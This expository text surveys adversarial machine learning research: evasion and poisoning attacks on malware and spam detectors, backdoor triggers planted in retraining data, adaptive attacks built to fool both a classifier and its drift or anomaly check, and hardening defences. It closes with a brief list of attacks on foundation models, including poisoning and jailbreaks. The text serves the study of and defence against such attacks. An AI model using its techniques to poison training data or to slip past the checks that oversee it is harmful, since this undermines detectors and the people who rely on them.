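In the main experiments, analysts inspected the 500 most unusual of 6,212 Windows files or 4,103 Android apps. The attacker knew 10% of the training data, trained surrogate models and computed one change to apply to all malware. The attacker could only increase feature values, and for Windows could change only 17 of the 2,381 features. Larger changes worked better against the classifier alone.

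| Change, computed on a surrogate classifier | Malware that passes the classifier |
|---|---|
| Windows, limit of 0.25 on features scaled from 0 to 1 | 77.7% |
| Windows, limit of 0.5 | 97.6% |
| Windows, limit of 1 | 100% |
| Android, 50 features | 72.1% |
| Android, 500 features | 98.9% |

When the malware also had to evade CADE, larger changes could make the attack less successful. A one-dimensional example shows why. Suppose malware clusters around 0 and legitimate files around 10, with a median distance of 1 in each class. The classifier flags anything below 5, and analysts inspect files whose CADE score, calculated with b = 1, is above 2.5.

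| Malware moved from 0 to | 4 | 7 | 9 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | flags | passes | passes | passes |
| CADE score | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |

An attacker who considers only the classifier prefers 16, which is furthest from the classifier's cut-off. But that file has moved past the legitimate files, so it goes to the analysts. Transcendent would treat it as a very typical legitimate file because it is so far from the boundary. In the experiments, large changes computed on a surrogate classifier did work better against Transcendent than against CADE.

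Yang and colleagues then used the same change as a backdoor trigger. They added it to legitimate files, kept their correct labels, and put the files in the retraining data. With the smallest changes, 1,000 poisoned files raised the attack's success rate against the classifier from 77.7% to 85.5% on Windows, and 4,000 raised it from 72.1% to 87.8% on Android. With the largest Windows change, poisoning could not raise the rate because evasion alone had already reached 100%.

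Adding more poisoned files could make the attack less successful against the combined system. The autoencoder has to keep different files distinguishable, and space around the centre of the legitimate files is limited, so it moved files with the trigger further out. In one Windows test with a small autoencoder, the average distance of the triggered files from that centre rose from 1.15 to 2.33 as the number of poisoned files grew from 100 to 1,000. A larger autoencoder did not always show this effect.

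These failures are weak evidence that drift detectors are secure. Each attack targeted either a surrogate classifier or a surrogate autoencoder, but not both, and an attacker who optimised against both might avoid overshooting. However, the attacker supplied every file added in retraining, which is more influence than most attackers would have.

### When evasion becomes poisoning

Disguised spam also becomes training data once someone collects and labels it. Suppose spammers add "meeting", "agenda" and "regards" to every message, and the toy filter's maker adds 1,000 of these messages, correctly labelled, to the original 1,000 spam messages. "Meeting" now occurs in 1,090 of the 2,000 spam messages and still in 30% of legitimate mail, so its weight rises from −1.2 to ln(0.545 / 0.30) ≈ +0.6. If "agenda" originally occurred in 7.4% of spam and 20% of legitimate mail, and "regards" in 22% and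 40%, their weights rise to +1.0 and +0.4. The weights of "free" and "winner" stay the same if these words are as common in the new spam as in the old.

| Message | Sum before | Sum after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam: the prize message with all three words added | 0.7 | 5.5 | now flagged |
| Legitimate: "Agenda for Monday's meeting. Regards, Anna" | −2.8 | 2.0 | now flagged |
| Legitimate: "Are you free for a meeting?" | 0.8 | 2.6 | now flagged |

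The filter now catches the disguised spam but also blocks Anna's mail, even though nobody tried to poison the filter. An attacker who did want to block mail like hers could send the same messages and would lose nothing if the filter caught them.

Retraining helps the defender much more when the disguise contains something that legitimate senders don't use. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 new messages spell "winner" as "w1nner". With the same correction for unseen words as in the "quillon" example, the misspelling gets a weight of about +5.5, which makes it stronger evidence of spam than the original word was. Disguises made of common words are harder to counter, though a filter that records pairs of words could learn that "free" together with "agenda" indicates spam without penalising "agenda" alone. Such a filter would need more data, and retraining it only on the latest attack could make its weights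 swing back and forth, as happened in the repeated spam game.

Evasion that goes unnoticed causes a different error. Suppose the maker treats delivered mail as legitimate unless a user reports it, and 50 disguised messages containing "free" go unreported. If "free" occurred in 111 of 1,000 spam messages and 15 of 1,000 legitimate ones, it now seems to occur in 65 of 1,050 legitimate messages. Retraining lowers the word's weight from +2.0 to +0.6, and spam containing only "free" then passes without disguise.

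If a defender selects unusual files for labelling, an attacker can get a harmless file into the training data by making it look strange enough. Yang and colleagues assume that the defender retrains on the most unusual files because the classifier is most likely to misjudge those, so the attacker's most unusual poisoned files are the ones selected. An attacker might also submit 500 very odd harmless files to use up the analysts' time, although the study doesn't test this.

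### The case for reacting

A defender who prepares for a particular attack may guess wrong. The spam filter was built for spammers who add "meeting", but they added "agenda" instead. A reactive defender would have seen "agenda" in reported spam and wouldn't have added protection against an attack that never came. Sethi and colleagues cite a 2012 result by Barth and colleagues that a reactive system does as well as a proactive one when the defender knows nothing about the attackers in advance.

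The argument for retraining is strongest when attacks recur and each one does limited damage, as with most spam. It is much weaker when a single successful attack would be disastrous, or when attackers mimic legitimate inputs so well that retraining has nothing to learn from, a problem Sethi and colleagues call *data nullification*.

A detector's original design affects how often this happens. As in the earlier example with two yes-or-no features, a detector that requires every feature is harder to get past by guessing, but retraining can't block the guesses that succeed. With ten features, such a detector lets through only one in 1,024 random guesses. A detector that checks only one feature lets through half of all guesses, but only one in 512 of these matches the legitimate example, and retraining can block the rest. These odds apply only to guessing, because an attacker who has a legitimate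 file can copy all ten features on the first attempt.

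## Designing detectors to withstand manipulation, and testing the claim

In proactive security, the designer simulates the attacker before the detector goes into service, whereas retraining begins after an attack. The designer specifies an attacker model, works out the best attack possible under that model, changes the detector so that this attack does less damage, and tests again. Changing a detector in this way is called *hardening*. The adversary-aware spam filter of 2004 was an early example.

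Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training data. Many hardening methods minimise the loss after the worst permitted change to each example:

minimise over w the average of [ max L(w, x′, y) over all x′ in Δ(x) ].

Here w is the detector's weights, L is the training loss, y is the correct label, and Δ(x) is the set of permitted alterations to the input x. The attacker solves the inner maximisation and the designer solves the outer minimisation. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) applies this *min–max problem* to neural networks and notes that it provides both a goal for training and a measure of robustness. Both depend on the choice of Δ, so a detector trained against the wrong set of alterations may still be easy to evade.

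### Robustness and regularisation in linear detectors

For a linear detector, we can solve the inner problem by hand. Suppose the detector flags an input if Σ wᵢxᵢ + b is positive, and the attacker can change each feature by at most ε. The attacker does best to lower every feature with a positive weight by ε and raise every feature with a negative weight by ε. The score then falls by

ε·|w₁| + ε·|w₂| + … = ε·Σ|wᵢ|.

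The formula changes with the limit on the attacker. The table compares two detectors that use four features, each between 0 and 1. Detector A has weights 4, 0, 0 and 0, and detector B has weights 1, 1, 1 and 1. With b = −2, both give a score of 2 to a malicious file whose features all equal 1.

| Limit on the attacker | Largest possible fall in the score | Lowest score, A | Lowest score, B |
|---|---|---|---|
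| Each feature changes by at most 0.3 | 0.3 × sum of absolute weights | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The squared changes add up to at most 0.36 | 0.6 × square root of the sum of squared weights | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| The changes add up to at most 1 | 1 × largest absolute weight | −2 | 1 |

Detectors A and B are equally robust against an attacker who can shift every feature slightly. An attacker who can change one feature completely gets the file past A but not B.

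Designers can therefore harden a linear detector by penalising the relevant measure of weight size during training. Developers had long penalised large weights, a practice called *regularisation*, to stop a detector from fitting chance patterns in its training data. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that regularising a linear SVM amounts to training it against a certain kind of worst-case disturbance.

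An SVM's loss on one example is max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), where f is the score and y is +1 for malicious and −1 for legitimate. Suppose an adversary can disturb the training examples, but the sizes of all the disturbances together must not exceed c. The highest total loss the adversary can cause is

Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ·f(xᵢ)) + c·‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is whichever measure of weight size in the table matches the limit on the disturbance. This is exactly what a regularised SVM minimises. The reason is that an example on the wrong side of the boundary already has a positive loss, and pushing it further in the wrong direction raises that loss by ‖w‖ per unit of disturbance. The adversary can do no better than to spend the whole budget on one such example. If the classes were perfectly separable, there might be no such example, and a small disturbance might cause no loss at all, so the theorem excludes that case.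 *Gaussian Robust Classification* (2011) remarks that the result sheds new light on the SVM's tuning parameter, the strength of the penalty. That strength is the size of the disturbance the SVM prepares for.

This doesn't make an ordinary SVM secure, because all the training examples share the budget c. With 10,000 examples, a budget that could move one example by 1 can move them all by an average of only 0.0001. Xu and colleagues consider it too pessimistic to let every example move independently. That is reasonable for random noise, but a spammer can add the same three harmless words to every message. The theorem also assumes disturbances can be equally large in opposite directions, whereas malware authors can often add features but not remove them.

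Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, designed a defence against attackers who change only a few features. Such attackers exploit the largest weights, as in the last row of the table, so Demontis and colleagues capped every weight of DREBIN, the linear Android malware detector. They chose the caps by simulation, balancing the ordinary detection rate against the average detection rate under attack.

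At a false positive rate of 1%, an attacker with perfect knowledge reduced the ordinary detector's detection rate to 60% by changing two features. With the caps, this took fifteen changes, and the detector caught only slightly less unaltered malware. The caps make the detector rely on many features, including redundant ones, rather than a few informative ones. Demontis and colleagues also tried using only features from an app's manifest, the file that lists its components and permissions, because attackers cannot easily remove these. That version detected significantly less unaltered malware.

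Forcing an attacker to make fifteen changes instead of two helps only if the changes are hard to make. McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, attacked both kinds of detector by transplanting code fragments from harmless apps into malware. In the setting most favourable to the attacker, 98.2% of the malware got past the detector with capped weights within twenty queries, compared with 99.1% for the ordinary SVM.

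### Certified guarantees

A *certified guarantee* is a proof that no permitted change can alter a detector's label for a given input. The formula for linear detectors provides such a proof. Detector B's score for the malicious file stays at 0.8 or above if each feature changes by at most 0.3, so no attack within that limit can get the file past B.

In the toy filter, adding harmless words can lower the prize message's score no lower than 0.7, so a cut-off of 0.5 would guarantee that the filter flags the message whatever words the spammer adds. But that cut-off would also flag "Are you free for a meeting?", which scores 0.8, and the guarantee would not cover misspellings such as "w1nner".

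Finding a neural network's lowest possible score usually takes too much computation, so certification methods compute a lower bound instead. This bound may be too low. Suppose a network computes two intermediate values, both equal to the input x, and its score is 1 plus the first value minus the second. The score is always 1. If x can be anywhere between 0 and 2 and the method bounds the two values separately, its lower bound is 1 + 0 − 2 = −1. The method therefore fails to certify the input, although no attack exists.

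A certificate is stronger evidence than a failed attack because it covers every attack within Δ, the set of changes it allows for, including attacks nobody has thought of. It gives no guarantee outside that set. For example, a proof that allows for small changes to each feature doesn't cover an attacker who adds a hundred new features.

### Adversarial training

When there is no formula for the inner maximum, the designer can search for it during training. This method is called *adversarial training*.

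1. Take a batch of training examples.
2. For each one, search for the permitted alteration that raises the loss most, for example by following the gradient for several steps.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the altered examples.
4. Repeat with a new batch, since the best alterations change with the weights.

The search may miss the worst alteration, and then the detector becomes robust only to the attacks the search can find. McFadden and colleagues measured how much this matters for seven kinds of Android malware detector.

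The attack uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. At each step, the program either adds a code fragment from a harmless app to the malware or submits the malware to a detector. It receives a large reward for getting the malware past the detector and a small penalty for each added fragment and failed submission. From these rewards and penalties it learns a *policy*, a reusable rule for choosing the next action. The attacker can learn the policy on a surrogate detector and then use it against a detector that returns only "malicious" or "benign".

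Across 1,764 combinations of surrogate and target, this attack got 78.8% of malware past the target within twenty queries, whereas Lowd and Meek's spammer needed thousands of queries for one message. Choosing the fragments at random succeeded for 59.4% of the malware, so much of the success came from having the fragments and not from the policy for choosing them. McFadden and colleagues calculated the results from each fragment's known effect on the features, which is less direct evidence than building and running every altered app.

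They then hardened the detectors in 15 rounds of adversarial training. One version used their own attack to generate training examples, and the other used APG, an older attack that greedily adds the fragments that lower the score most. Afterwards, they ran both attacks on the hardened detectors, with full access to them.

| Attack used in training | Malware that evades detection with REPLICANT | Malware that evades detection with APG |
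|---|---|---|
| APG | 62.4% | 35.6% |
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% |

The random forest trained against APG had an evasion rate of 7.8% when attacked with APG, but 77.4% when attacked with REPLICANT. A designer who tested it only with the attack used in training would have thought it nearly secure. McFadden and colleagues explain that APG is deterministic and concentrates on a small set of fragments, while their own program, REPLICANT, tries many combinations as it learns and so produces more varied training examples.

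Even the better training method gave little protection against attackers who had code fragments left out of training. In another experiment, McFadden and colleagues withheld half the fragments from training. Attackers limited to the fragments used in training succeeded for 8.7% of the malware, but attackers with the full collection succeeded for 91.3%. Real attackers can take code from any harmless app, so they are likely to have fragments that the designer never used.

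### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Hardened detectors often perform worse on unaltered inputs. When the toy filter retrained on disguised spam, it began to block Anna's mail, and training on simulated disguises would have had the same effect. A hardened detector makes less use of features that attackers can easily change, but those features may still help classify everyone else's inputs.

Training against REPLICANT reduces some detectors' performance more than others'. The table shows the effect on performance in the first month of use and the evasion rates that remained after training.

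| Detector | F1 before hardening | F1 after hardening | Evasion with REPLICANT | Evasion with APG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear SVM | 0.817 | 0.737 | 9.8% | 10.1% |
| Linear SVM with capped weights | 0.787 | 0.608 | 8.9% | 9.3% |
| Random forest | 0.833 | 0.818 | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| HCC, a neural network | 0.823 | 0.817 | 18.2% | 51.2% |
| Average of all seven | 0.804 | 0.748 | 9.9% | 16.3% |

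The random forest lost little accuracy and ended up the hardest to evade, while the SVM with capped weights lost far more and was easier to evade. The accuracy lost in making a detector robust therefore varies between detectors. The linear detectors may lose more because they can only raise or lower the weight of each feature, whereas a forest can learn that a harmless feature counts for less in combination with suspicious ones. McFadden and colleagues did not test this explanation.

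Whether the loss in performance is justified depends on how many attackers would otherwise get through, as in the earlier comparison of filters A and B. A fall in F1 from 0.787 to 0.608 would be hard to justify if most of the malware the detector receives is unaltered.

### Hardening a detector that keeps adapting

A detector that is used for a long time also has to cope with natural drift. McFadden and colleagues compared five ways of maintaining their detectors over three years. Active learning added 400 newly labelled apps a month.

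| Method | Average F1 over three years | Evasion, attacker with access to scores | Evasion, attacker who sees only labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates or hardening | 0.267 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Active learning | 0.498 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Adversarial training before use | 0.295 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial training, then active learning | 0.479 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Combined method | 0.490 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

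Active learning kept the detectors up to date but left them almost as easy to evade as before. Adversarial training stopped nearly all the attacks, but the detectors still lost accuracy over time almost as badly as untreated ones. Updating the adversarially trained detectors with ordinary apps then made them easier to evade again, though only partly, presumably because the new training examples contained no simulated attacks. The combined method avoids this by running a round of adversarial training on each month's new malware and adding the resulting disguised versions to the update.

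These results show that a detector can be both robust and adaptive, but the evasion rates are probably too low. The attackers had learned their policies beforehand and did not retrain them as the detectors changed. When attackers trained against the hardened detectors in the earlier test, they got 9.9% to 16.3% of the malware through, rather than 0.1%. An attacker who kept adapting might also get considerably more than 0.6% past the combined method.

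*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, April 2026), a study of Windows malware, supports a similarly limited conclusion. It examines AdvDA, a neural network that classifies files converted into images. Each month, AdvDA trains on older labelled files and 500 recent ones. It learns internal features that look alike in both groups, so that what it has learned from old malware also applies to new malware.

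One of their attacks slightly changes the image's pixels, using full knowledge of the detector. The other, MalGuise, alters a working program by redirecting some of its function calls through added code, and uses only the detector's confidence score. The averages below come from five monthly updates. "Large" pixel changes are up to 8/255 of the brightness range, and "small" ones are up to 2/255.

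| Attack used in training | Evasion with large pixel changes | Evasion with MalGuise | Unaltered malware detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| Small pixel changes | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| Large pixel changes | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% |
| MalGuise, recent files only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| MalGuise, old and recent files | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

Training on small pixel changes reduced the success rate of attacks using equally small changes from 100% to 3.2%, but it gave little protection against larger ones. Training on pixel changes did not reliably help against MalGuise, and training on MalGuise gave no protection against pixel changes. The detector trained on recent files altered by MalGuise kept almost all its ordinary detection rate, so here too a detector could both adapt to drift and resist a known attack. Applying MalGuise to old training files as well lowered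 the evasion rate by only two more points, but it cut ordinary detection by more than half and made each update take 18.4 hours instead of 0.76.

Changing pixels is the less realistic of the two attacks. An altered image may not correspond to any program that runs, so the attack's 100% success rate is weak evidence of the threat from real malware. MalGuise's low success rate does not prove that the undefended detector is secure. MalGuise succeeded more than 90% of the time against a detector that reads raw bytes, and Li and colleagues think AdvDA's image network is insensitive to small local changes. If so, an attack that makes more widespread changes might succeed more often.

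### Games and randomised detectors

Real attackers will adapt to a detector that was hardened against simulated attacks on an earlier version. Game-theoretic methods aim to find a detector that remains a good choice after both sides have responded. Brückner and Scheffer studied games in which the defender chooses the weights of a detector of fixed form, such as logistic regression, a linear detector that outputs a probability. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, by Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, reports that this work identified conditions under which the game has exactly one equilibrium in which neither side randomises. This helps a designer because, with several equilibria, a detector prepared for one may do badly if the attacker follows another.

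Dritsoula and colleagues do not restrict the form of the detector, and conclude that the defender has to randomise. In their model, the attacker receives a reward that depends on the attack and incurs a penalty if detected. The defender gains what the attacker loses through detection, but is penalised for false alarms.

Suppose a spammer can send many messages a day, for a reward of 5, or only a few, for a reward of 2. A spammer who is detected loses 6. There are 15 legitimate users for every spammer, a fifth of them send many messages, and the mail provider loses 1 for each false alarm. If the provider always flags heavy senders, spammers will send only a few messages. The provider then catches no spammers and loses 3 per spammer to false alarms, so it stops flagging. When it stops, the spammers go back to sending many messages.

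This is the same kind of cycle as in the repeated spam game, and randomisation can end it. If the provider flags heavy senders half the time, sending many messages earns 5 − 3 = 2 on average, the same as sending a few. If half the spammers send many messages, flagging heavy senders gains 6 × 0.5 = 3, which equals the loss from false alarms. Neither side can then do better by changing its behaviour.

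In the general model, the defender chooses at random between cut-offs on the attacker's reward, and the attacker largely imitates legitimate behaviour among the most rewarding attacks. The defender has to know those rewards and how legitimate users behave, and the game is played only once. If a spam filter makes a new random decision each time, a spammer who can resend a message will soon get it through, so in practice the provider would have to make one random decision for each sender and keep to it.

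### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs

A detector can also skip classification for inputs that lie far from all its training data, and instead send them to an analyst or treat them as malicious. This closes blind spots without the designer having to guess a particular attack, but like anomaly detection, it raises false alarms and doesn't protect against mimicry.

Researchers hoped for a more precise check that would recognise manipulated images by some telltale property. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such methods from seven papers, all published within about a year. Many missed manipulated images even when the attacker didn't know about the check, and all ten failed against attacks designed specifically for them.

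### Adaptive attacks

An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called an *adaptive attack*. If the defence consists of a classifier with score g and a check with suspicion score r, the attacker can simply include both in the objective:

minimise g(x′) + c·r(x′),

where c determines how much the attacker cares about the check. In the earlier example with CADE, such an attacker would move the malware to 9 and pass both tests. Testing only with an attacker who ignores CADE, and so overshoots to 16, would make the defence look far more secure than it is.

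Carlini and Wagner concluded that the properties earlier researchers had thought intrinsic to manipulated images belonged only to images made by particular attacks. An attacker who knew about a property could avoid it.

Other defences passed weak tests because their scores were almost flat. The same problem had stalled plain gradient descent against the neural networks in the 2013 PDF experiment. Athalye and colleagues showed in 2018 that several recently published defences for image classifiers seemed robust because of this effect. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke a further series of defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks, so designers who try an adaptive attack may not have chosen the right one. A re-test of twelve defences for language models in October 2025 had a similar outcome.

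Designers can catch some weak tests by checking what happens as the limit on the attacker's changes grows. An attacker who can change every feature without limit can copy a legitimate file exactly, and so must evade detection. If the detection rate on the security evaluation curve levels off well above zero, the simulated attack is missing disguises that exist. Passing this check doesn't prove the test is strong, because an attack that succeeds without limits can still miss the best disguise within a small limit.

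*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives another test that requires no attack. Suppose a classifier with a check accepts and correctly labels unaltered inputs, and when an attacker alters an input by at most ε, either the check rejects it or the classifier still labels it correctly. We can then use the pair to build a classifier that never rejects an input and correctly labels every input altered by at most ε/2.

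1. Search all inputs within ε/2 of the one received.
2. Pick any input that the check accepts.
3. Output the label that the original classifier gives to it.

The search always finds something, because the unaltered original lies within ε/2 of the input and the check accepts it. Whatever the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so if the check accepts it, its label is correct. For example, if a check catches every malicious PDF disguised with up to 20 changes, then a classifier exists that correctly labels every malicious PDF disguised with up to 10.

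The search would take far too long to be practical, but the new classifier needs no more training data than the old one. The designers of a check can therefore ask whether they believe such a robust classifier exists. Tramèr applied this reasoning to 14 published checks for manipulated images, and the reported results for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any yet built. Those checks had probably faced only weak attacks, but the reasoning doesn't strictly refute their results, because such a classifier might exist and just be too slow to run.

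## The surveys that established the field

The experiments described so far involve different detectors and attackers, and the researchers often use different words for the same thing. A survey can propose common terms, map which attacks and defences researchers have studied, and trace who had an idea first. It can't establish how often attacks happen, because it counts papers, and researchers study attacks for many reasons besides how common they are. It also can't establish that a defence works. A survey written before Carlini and Wagner's tests could have listed ten published ways to recognise manipulated images, all of which failed those tests.

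### Attacks on the whole pipeline

The surveys since 2016 build on the attack classifications of 2006 to 2014. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) found that work on attacks was scattered across machine learning, security, statistics and the theory of computation. They proposed studying the whole system around a learned model instead of the learning algorithm alone. In an intrusion detector, for example, equipment captures network traffic, software turns it into features, the model labels the traffic, and the system acts on the label, perhaps by blocking an address. An attacker can interfere at any stage. The attack on PDFrate partly exploited the conversion of files into features, since PDFrate read parts of the file that PDF readers ignore.

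Papernot and colleagues describe both poisoning and evasion as violations of stationarity, the first in training and the second in use.

Their most ambitious result is a "no free lunch" theorem. Take a family of detectors, such as all linear filters, and let R be the lowest expected loss that any of them can achieve on ordinary data. Suppose an attacker can produce data on which even the best member of the family has an expected loss of R + α. If the attacker is present with probability q, then every detector in the family has an expected loss of at least

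(1 − q)·R + q·(R + α) = R + qα.

For example, if every linear filter misclassifies at least 4% of ordinary mail and at least 24% of altered mail, and the attacker is present 10% of the time, then any linear filter has an expected error of at least 6%.

The proof is short because the definition of the attack already contains most of the result: α measures the damage that no detector in the family can prevent. Papernot and colleagues use an illustration to argue that such attacks are common, but they leave open when the attacks exist.

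They also prove that a more flexible family can recover some of the loss if there is enough data to train it and the attacker doesn't find an equally effective attack on it. The proof assumes that some detector could do much better on the attacker's data, which rules out perfect mimicry. They also remark that accuracy and robustness don't conflict, because a classifier that labels every possible input correctly can't be manipulated, but mimicry makes such a classifier impossible.

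The survey concluded that attackers can use surrogate models to evade any defence that hides the gradient without correcting the model's mistakes. Papernot had co-designed one such defence, *distillation*, which flattens a network's score by training it on the probabilities that another network assigns instead of on plain labels. He and others then evaded it by following the gradient of a surrogate. The survey's conclusion has held up well, and the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke two years after the survey had the same weakness.

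### Know the adversary, be proactive, protect yourself

Biggio and Roli organise their survey, *Wild Patterns*, around three rules for the designer. It covers spam filters, malware detectors and deep networks that classify images.

"Know your adversary" means writing down an attacker model. "Be proactive" means simulating the attacks this model allows and hardening the detector before deployment.

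Biggio and Roli use the history of image spam to illustrate the alternative, which is to react to each attack as it comes. Spammers had been misspelling suspicious words and adding harmless ones. In 2005 they began putting the whole message in an attached picture, which text filters couldn't read. Defenders responded with signatures of known spam pictures and with software that extracts text from images. Spammers then covered the pictures with random noise, much like the distorted letters websites use to block bots. Defenders next trained detectors on visual properties of the pictures. Image spam has since declined, but spammers have kept inventing other tricks.

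A proactive designer who simulated every possible change of words in 2004 might have hardened a filter against "meeting" and "agenda", but would still have missed a message sent as a picture. Biggio and Roli acknowledge that simulation covers only attacks the designer can imagine, and that in security the real danger often comes from attacks nobody has imagined. They suggest that detectors should recognise unfamiliar inputs and refer them to a person, which would bring back the false alarms of anomaly detection.

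Their third rule, "protect yourself", therefore includes reactive defences as well as proactive ones. Defenders should collect new attacks with honeypots, retrain often, and have experts check the detector's decisions. Biggio and Roli divide proactive defences into two groups:

- *Security by design* assumes that the attacker knows everything about the detector. Examples are robust training and the rejection of inputs far from the training data.
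- *Security by obscurity* withholds information. A provider might collect training data at random times and places, restrict access to the detector, or add randomness to its answers.

Biggio and Roli regard it as an open question how much random answers hinder an attacker who is training a surrogate.

They argue, less convincingly, that poisoned examples must differ from the rest of the training data to have any effect, so defenders can treat them as outliers. The earlier voucher example is a counterexample, because the attack succeeded without any outliers.

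### When did the field begin?

Biggio and Roli date adversarial machine learning to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues modelled spam filtering as a game between filter and spammer. Lowd and Meek followed in 2005 with attacks that work by querying the classifier. Many researchers have since dated the field to Szegedy and colleagues' 2014 paper on images because it drew so much attention, which Biggio and Roli call the primary misconception about the field.

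They also point to signs of an organised research community before 2014. The machine-learning conference NIPS hosted a workshop on the subject in 2007, and the journal *Machine Learning* published a special issue on it in 2010. A regular workshop on AI and security reached its tenth edition in 2017.

It is harder to show that later researchers merely rediscovered earlier results. Biggio and Roli cite surrogate models and repeated gradient steps as examples of methods their community already had. But they describe the gradient attacks of 2013 and 2014 as parallel discoveries that started from different questions, since Szegedy's group had not set out to evade a detector.

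The surveys also disagree about who first observed that attacks transfer between models. Papernot and colleagues credit Szegedy's group. Biggio and Roli claim the first such experiment for their 2013 evasion paper, at least for a surrogate that used the same algorithm as the target but different training data. Both helped write that paper, so they have an interest in the claim.

The year 2004 is a reasonable starting point for research in which someone designs an attack on a learned detector and then a detector that anticipates the attack. Under a broader definition, the field is older. Kearns and Li had studied learning from maliciously altered examples well before then, and Biggio and Roli themselves mention earlier work by Matsumoto and colleagues, who fooled fingerprint readers with fake fingers made of a plastic-like material.

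The dispute matters in practice because people learned different habits from the two traditions. The misconception that adversarial examples must be minimally perturbed comes from image research, and the security evaluation curve comes from work on spam and malware.

### What the work on deep networks added

Szegedy and colleagues, who coined the term "adversarial example", showed that the problem extends far beyond security tools. It also affected networks that recognised objects in photographs very accurately and had been built without an attacker in mind.

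Goodfellow and colleagues made attacks on such networks much cheaper with the *fast gradient sign method*, which Papernot and colleagues describe. The attacker changes every feature by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction raises the training loss L:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇L).

For a linear detector, this is the worst-case attack worked out in the previous section. For a neural network it is only an approximation, but the attacker needs to compute the gradient just once. A network for handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. The method is fast enough that the designers could also use it for adversarial training, which reduced the error rate to 17.9%. This result applies to the fast attack and is weak evidence of robustness to stronger ones.

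Other researchers attacked models that they could reach only over the internet. Papernot and colleagues report an attack in which the attacker has no training data. The attacker creates artificial inputs, submits them to the remote model for labeling, and trains a surrogate on the labels. A network hosted by the company MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of the images designed using the surrogate. In a follow-up study, a simpler model hosted by Amazon misclassified 96% of the altered inputs.

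Researchers also carried out attacks in the physical world. Kurakin and colleagues printed altered images and photographed the printouts, and a network still misclassified many of the photographs. Sharif and colleagues printed a pattern on eyeglass frames that made a face-recognition model misidentify the wearer. In both cases the alteration had to work after being captured by a camera, so it often had to be larger than one made directly to the pixels.

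### Mapping the research on poisoning

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), whose co-authors include Biggio and Roli, covers poisoning in much more detail. It reviews more than 100 papers published over 15 years and compares attacks with the defences tested against them.

One formula covers all three aims of poisoning. The attacker chooses the poisoned examples to maximise

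a·(loss on ordinary inputs) − b·(loss on the attacker's chosen inputs),

where the second loss treats the attacker's preferred labels as correct. With a = 1 and b = 0, the attacker wants a general loss of accuracy. With a = −1 and b = 1, the attacker wants the detector to keep working on ordinary inputs and to give the preferred label to the chosen ones. That describes both an error on a particular message and a backdoor such as "quillon", where the chosen inputs are all those containing the trigger.

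According to the survey by Cinà and colleagues, research on attacks that reduce a model's overall accuracy began in computer security in 2006, while attacks that cause targeted errors or plant backdoors appeared only in 2017. Since then, most work has been on images. The survey classifies about 45 attacks and more than 70 defences in computer vision, but for security applications it provides little more than a list of references.

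The survey's most useful contribution is its comparison of attacks and defences, which shows where tests are missing. Researchers had tested around fifty defences against backdoors triggered by a small patch on the image, such as a white square, but only eleven against triggers that occur naturally in a picture, such as a pair of glasses. They had tested none against optimised attacks that lower general accuracy while leaving every label correct. This last gap matters for spam filters, whose attackers usually can't choose the label.

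These numbers show what researchers tested, and a defence that was tested may still not work. Researchers had tested only about a sixth of the defences against more than one kind of trigger. Cinà and colleagues list four papers with attacks designed to defeat particular defences, and the ones on backdoors mostly broke the same few defences. The fifty defences against patches are also not evidence that real attackers use patches. Researchers may favour patches simply because they are easy to add to an image and easy to compare between papers.

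Cinà and colleagues also criticise the attacks. Some papers assume that the attacker controls almost the entire training set, which makes success unsurprising. Others optimise an attack for a few test images and measure its success on the same images. Such an attack might fail on a new photograph of the same object in different light.

They argue that their classification also applies to other kinds of data. That seems right for the categories but less so for the results, because a trigger in a photograph may have to be invisible to people, whereas a trigger in malware has to leave the program working.

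### A reference vocabulary from NIST

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published an attack taxonomy on 4 January 2024 and an updated edition on 24 March 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) wrote the current edition, which is also called *Adversarial Machine Learning*, like the 2011 paper by Huang and colleagues. Oprea also co-wrote *Wild Patterns Reloaded*.

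The taxonomy classifies attacks by the type of learning, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, which also appear in earlier attacker models. NIST added a glossary. According to NIST's summary of the report, the purpose is to provide a common language for other standards and practice guides.

The report separates *predictive* AI, which includes detectors, from *generative* AI, which produces text or images. Finadium's *NIST finalizes guidelines for adversarial attacks on AI systems* reports that the 2025 edition restructured the part on generative systems to keep up with new attacks. The guidelines are voluntary. They can help a buyer and a seller agree on what "evasion" means, but describing a product in NIST's terms doesn't make it harder to evade.

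### Foundation models

A *foundation model*, such as the language model behind a chatbot, is a large model, trained on broad data, that developers adapt to many tasks. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) sorts attacks on these models by what the attacker starts from and what the attack affects.

| Direction | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Data to data | Decrypting protected data without the key, removing watermarks |
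| Data to model | Poisoning, harmful fine-tuning, jailbreaks |
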